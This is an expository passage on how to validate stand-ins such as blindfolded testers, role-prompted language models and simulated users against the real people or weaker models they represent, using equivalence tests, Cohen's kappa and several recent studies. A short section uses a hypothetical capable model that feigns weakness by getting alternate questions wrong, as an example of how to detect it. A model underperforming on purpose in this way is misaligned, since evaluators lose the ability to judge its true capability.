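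### Whether limited models adapt

Step 2 is true of many blind people but not of someone who lost their sight last week. It is also true of some machines. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a given point in simulated houses while sensing only their own movement. In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal 95.1 percent of the time, about as often as an agent with a depth camera (94.0 percent). Their routes were less direct, scoring 62.9 for efficiency compared with 83.0 for the agent with the camera.

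The agents had learned to cope without sight. They spent most of their time near walls, which they followed towards the goal. They had no collision sensor, but a simple classifier could detect with 98 percent accuracy, from their internal memory, whether they had just hit something. Agents without memory almost never reached the goal.

These habits also depended on how the agents learned. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in only one house, it memorised the routes there and didn't learn to follow walls. It succeeded every time in that house but failed every time in a new one. Training the agent blind therefore wasn't enough to teach it to move without sight in general.

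Most of the limited language models in earlier sections have no comparable expertise. A small model that fails at algebra hasn't learned other ways to do it, and a model whose training data left out biology hasn't learned to manage without it. These models are weaker or know less, so a stand-in for them has little adaptation to miss. Step 2 therefore fails for them, and any gap between the stand-in and the real model must come mostly from something else, usually the stand-in's leftover ability.

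### Errors in opposite directions

Blindfolded people and prompted models differ mainly in the direction of their errors. Blindfolded people often do too badly, chiefly because they lack skills that blind people have, whereas models with a role prompt often do too well, chiefly because they keep skills that their targets lack. For example, the sighted programmers Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah tested were slower than the blind ones, while models told to act like fifth-graders far outscored real pupils. A researcher who had learned from blindfold studies to adjust a stand-in's score upwards would make the models' error worse.

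Restricted agents are more like blindfolded people. The agent without a mouse could still see the screen, but it lacked blind users' habits of checking and repairing. Models trained to forget knowledge are closer to role-prompted models, since much of the knowledge often remains in their weights.

The word "limited" also covers two very different things. Blind people lack one sense, but the blind programmers' results show that they are not less able versions of sighted people. A small language model is usually worse than a large one at nearly everything. The argument is about how researchers choose stand-ins, and is no reason to compare blind people with weak models. That comparison would be the same kind of mistake as a student makes when they take off a blindfold and decide that blind people can't live alone.

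Step 4 is therefore only partly true. The argument is a reason to check an AI stand-in, but researchers can't use it to predict the direction or size of the error. The case for checking also no longer depends on blindfold studies, because researchers have now compared AI stand-ins directly with pupils, blind computer users and models that never learned a subject. The blindfold studies are more useful for deciding what to check, since they include several cases where blindfolded and blind people were equally accurate but used different methods.

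### How close is close enough

To validate a stand-in, researchers have to measure at least some real targets and decide how large a gap they can accept. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out any larger gap. In the usual version, the stand-in passes if:

|G| + 1.645 × SE < δ

G is the measured proxy gap, SE is its standard error, and δ is the margin. The 1.645 means the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the gap must fit within the margin.

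Suppose the invented online shop will accept a gap of up to 10 percentage points. Blindfolded testers complete 72 percent of purchases and blind shoppers complete 70 percent, with one attempt each. With 50 people in each group, the gap plus the allowance for sampling error is about 2 + 14.9 = 16.9 points, so the testers fail even though the gap is only 2 points. With 200 people in each group, the total is about 2 + 7.5 = 9.5 points, and they pass.

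Adding more simulated shoppers can't make up for a shortage of real ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out that uncertainty about the human result limits how small a margin of equivalence a study can establish. With 12 blind shoppers making one purchase each, the margin can't be smaller than about 22 points, even with a million simulated shoppers. Giving each person several tasks would help somewhat, but studies with six to twelve blind participants can still rarely show that a stand-in is equivalent to them. Researchers should say so when they report a good match.

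Researchers should set the margin before seeing the data, according to the decision that depends on the result. A shop might ask how far off the completion rate could be before it would choose a different design. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of AI models that label data, bases the margin on how much human labellers differ from one another. This avoids holding the stand-in to an impossible standard, but it also lets a poor stand-in pass if people differ a lot.

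### Passing by doing nothing

Researchers often want to know how much a change, such as a new message or a redesigned page, affects people. A stand-in can pass an equivalence test on that effect without reacting to the change at all. If a redesign helps blind shoppers by 3 points and the test's margin is 10, a simulated shopper that responds the same way to both pages is off by only 3 points, which is within the margin.

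Shao and colleagues checked how often this happens by reanalysing GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments, which included 156 comparisons between groups. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed on 58 comparisons, but always predicting "no effect" would also have passed on 42 of those. A simulation with the same random noise as GPT-4 but no reaction to anything would have passed on about 61.

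The other 16 passes are better evidence, because a prediction of no effect failed there. An unresponsive simulation would have produced only about 1.6 such passes, so GPT-4 did predict some real effects.

A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a similar problem when Shao and colleagues had it play the respondents in two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. It passed three of the four main tests about what respondents intended to do, but a model that always predicted no effect would have passed all four. The message changed real people's beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations and simulated respondents' beliefs by 0.065. The shop can apply the same check by asking whether a tester who saw no difference between its two pages would also have passed.

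### Errors on the same questions

Two groups can have equal scores but fail on different questions. For example, a weak model might be unable to answer the second half of a ten-question test, while a capable model pretending to be weak gets every other question wrong.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
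| Feigning model | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |

Both models score 50 percent, so the proxy gap is zero. They agree on six of the ten questions, since both are right on 1, 3 and 5 and both are wrong on 6, 8 and 10. Two unrelated models with these scores would agree on half the questions on average, because there is a 0.5 × 0.5 chance that both are right and the same chance that both are wrong.

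Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it to compare the errors of people and machines:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the two models, κ = (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. A value of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance. A better stand-in that answered questions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 correctly would agree with the weak model on eight questions, giving a κ of 0.6.

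Ten questions are far too few for a real test. If the feigning model had chosen its five correct answers at random, it would have reached a kappa of 0.2 or more half the time. With scores of 50 percent, it takes about 100 questions for a kappa of 0.2 to be clearly above chance.

Real targets also disagree with one another, so researchers need to know how much. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group shapes, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between pairs of people averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A good stand-in should agree with the targets about as well as they agree with each other.

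Kappa is also hard to interpret when scores differ. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) warns that a gap in accuracy can itself keep kappa low. Suppose a strong model gets nine of the ten questions right, including all five that the weak model gets right. These models also agree on six questions, so kappa is again 0.2, but that is the highest value possible with those two scores. Researchers should therefore report kappa alongside both scores.

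When Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on line drawings, the two agreed on which pictures were hard at a rate close to chance. The networks agreed with one another more than the people agreed with one another. But even a high kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, wouldn't prove that two systems work alike, because two sorting programs can use different steps and always produce the same list. Kappa also doesn't measure whether two systems give the same wrong answer.

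### Rankings, methods and a correction

A full validation also compares rankings and methods. Researchers can give targets and stand-ins the same designs and see whether both groups rank them in the same order. They can also compare what each group does, such as how often people check the cursor or go back a step. For a model altered to lack some knowledge, they can also test relearning.

At least one test should remove whatever the stand-in might be relying on. Blindfolded shoppers remember other online shops, so their test could use a page with the "pay" button in an unusual place. A model prompted to play a pupil could be given questions above that pupil's level.

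If a stand-in fails, researchers may still be able to correct its results. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, recommend combining a small number of real participants with many simulated ones. In the simplest version, researchers measure the average difference between real and simulated answers on cases that have both, then adjust the large simulated sample's average by that difference. If simulated shoppers score 23 percentage points below real ones on the shared cases and 45 percent in the large sample, the corrected estimate is 68 percent.

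The correction works only if the shared cases are representative of the rest. It also barely reduces the number of real participants needed unless the simulation predicts how individual people differ. For example, a simulated shopper that always gives the same answer adds no information to what the real people provide.

### Simulated shoppers with a customer-service agent

Developers now often test AI agents on simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people. Both tried to complete shopping tasks, such as returning an item, by talking to a customer-service agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. A task's level depended on how many times, from zero to five, the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user.

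By design, the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50 percent. With people in the United States it was 45.2 percent, an overall gap of only about 5 points. But when the researchers compared the results at each level of simulated success, the average gap, ignoring direction, was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated user, and only 39 percent of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent.

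Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably luck. An agent that succeeds one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks at the lowest level would have gone better on another try. Luck is less likely to explain the drop from 60 to 39 percent, because the agent's average across all the retail tasks was about 68 percent and repeated attempts should have moved towards that average.

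The simulated users also matched some people better than others.

| American participants | Agent succeeded | Average gap by level, points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, aged 55 or over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, aged 55 or over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The last group had only 22 people, but the difference between the two dialects was significant overall. The result also depended on which model played the user. On the full set of 115 tasks, the same agent succeeded 67 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 76 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

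Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 49 percent of those with simulated users and 24 percent of those with people. With people, the user was more often at fault, for example by misunderstanding the instructions. A developer who saw only the simulated conversations would work on the agent's mistakes and do too little to help it handle confused customers.

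### Simulated customers who stay interested

The people in that study had instructions to complete a purchase or return, so they had no reason to lose interest and walk away, as real customers can. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for their child. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

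The test stopped a conversation partway through and gave a model the transcript so far and the customer's profile. The model then wrote the customer's next message. An AI judge rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The table shows how much higher the simulated messages scored than the real ones, on average.

| Simulator | Customers who didn't buy | Customers who bought |
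|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| Claude, told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 |

Real customers who never bought resisted in 25 percent of the messages, but their simulated versions resisted in only 13.5 percent. When one real customer wrote "No need", the simulated customer asked to hear more. The difference was largest after the agent made a sales pitch. Real customers were then considering the purchase 45 percent of the time and simulated ones 75 percent, so an agent trained on these simulations would learn to pitch too much.

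Telling Claude that it could be bored or impatient brought the average error down from +0.24 to −0.04. The error for non-buyers shrank, but the simulated buyers became too reluctant. Liang Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

This conclusion goes too far, because even a perfect simulator would make some errors of this kind. Two customers' conversations may be identical until one writes "no thanks" and the other writes "how do I pay?" The simulator receives the same text for both up to that point, so its replies will on average be too keen for the first customer and too reluctant for the second. The last row of the table shows this pattern. The +0.24 average error is therefore firmer evidence of a fault than the remaining difference between buyers and non-buyers. A fairer test would let whole conversations run and count how many simulated customers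 leave.

### When an imperfect stand-in is good enough

Defenders of stand-ins can reply that researchers often don't need an exact match. Sears and Hanson accept stand-ins for preliminary tests, and Wang and colleagues accept that researchers may want simulated participants for pilot studies. Hullman and colleagues describe using simulations to find problems in a study, such as instructions participants might misunderstand, before running it with people.

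This reply is right when researchers can confirm a fault without relying on the stand-in. If a blindfolded tester finds a button that the screen reader announces only as "button", the missing label is a real fault even though the tester is sighted. Fixing it before blind people test the page leaves them more time to find problems that only they would notice. *NeuroDivSim* uses simulation in a similar way. Its language model generates assumptions about how someone might use an interface, and designers can inspect and change them without treating them as a neurodivergent person's testimony.

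Finding no faults is much weaker evidence. An agent that can see the screen may click an unlabelled button without trouble. Simulated participants can also miss faults in the questions themselves. One researcher in *'Simulacrum of Stories'* had assumed that apps give drivers little information, but some drivers replied that they had all they needed, whereas the language model tended to accept a question's premise.

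Pilot work can also mislead researchers when they use it to decide what to test next. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects from 156 published studies, but also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of cases where people had shown none. A team that used the models to choose its next experiment could spend months on an effect that doesn't exist. Likewise, a shop shouldn't drop one of two checkout pages based on tests with blindfolded people before blind shoppers have tried both.

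Even a stand-in that matched perfectly would be open to the objection that the people it represents had no part in the design decisions. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* invokes the disability movement's principle of "nothing about us without us", which asks for disabled people to have a real say in what designers build. Blind participants can tell a designer that the whole product is a bad idea, or that a different problem matters more to them. A blindfolded student has no standing to decide that for them, even if the student's completion times match theirs exactly.
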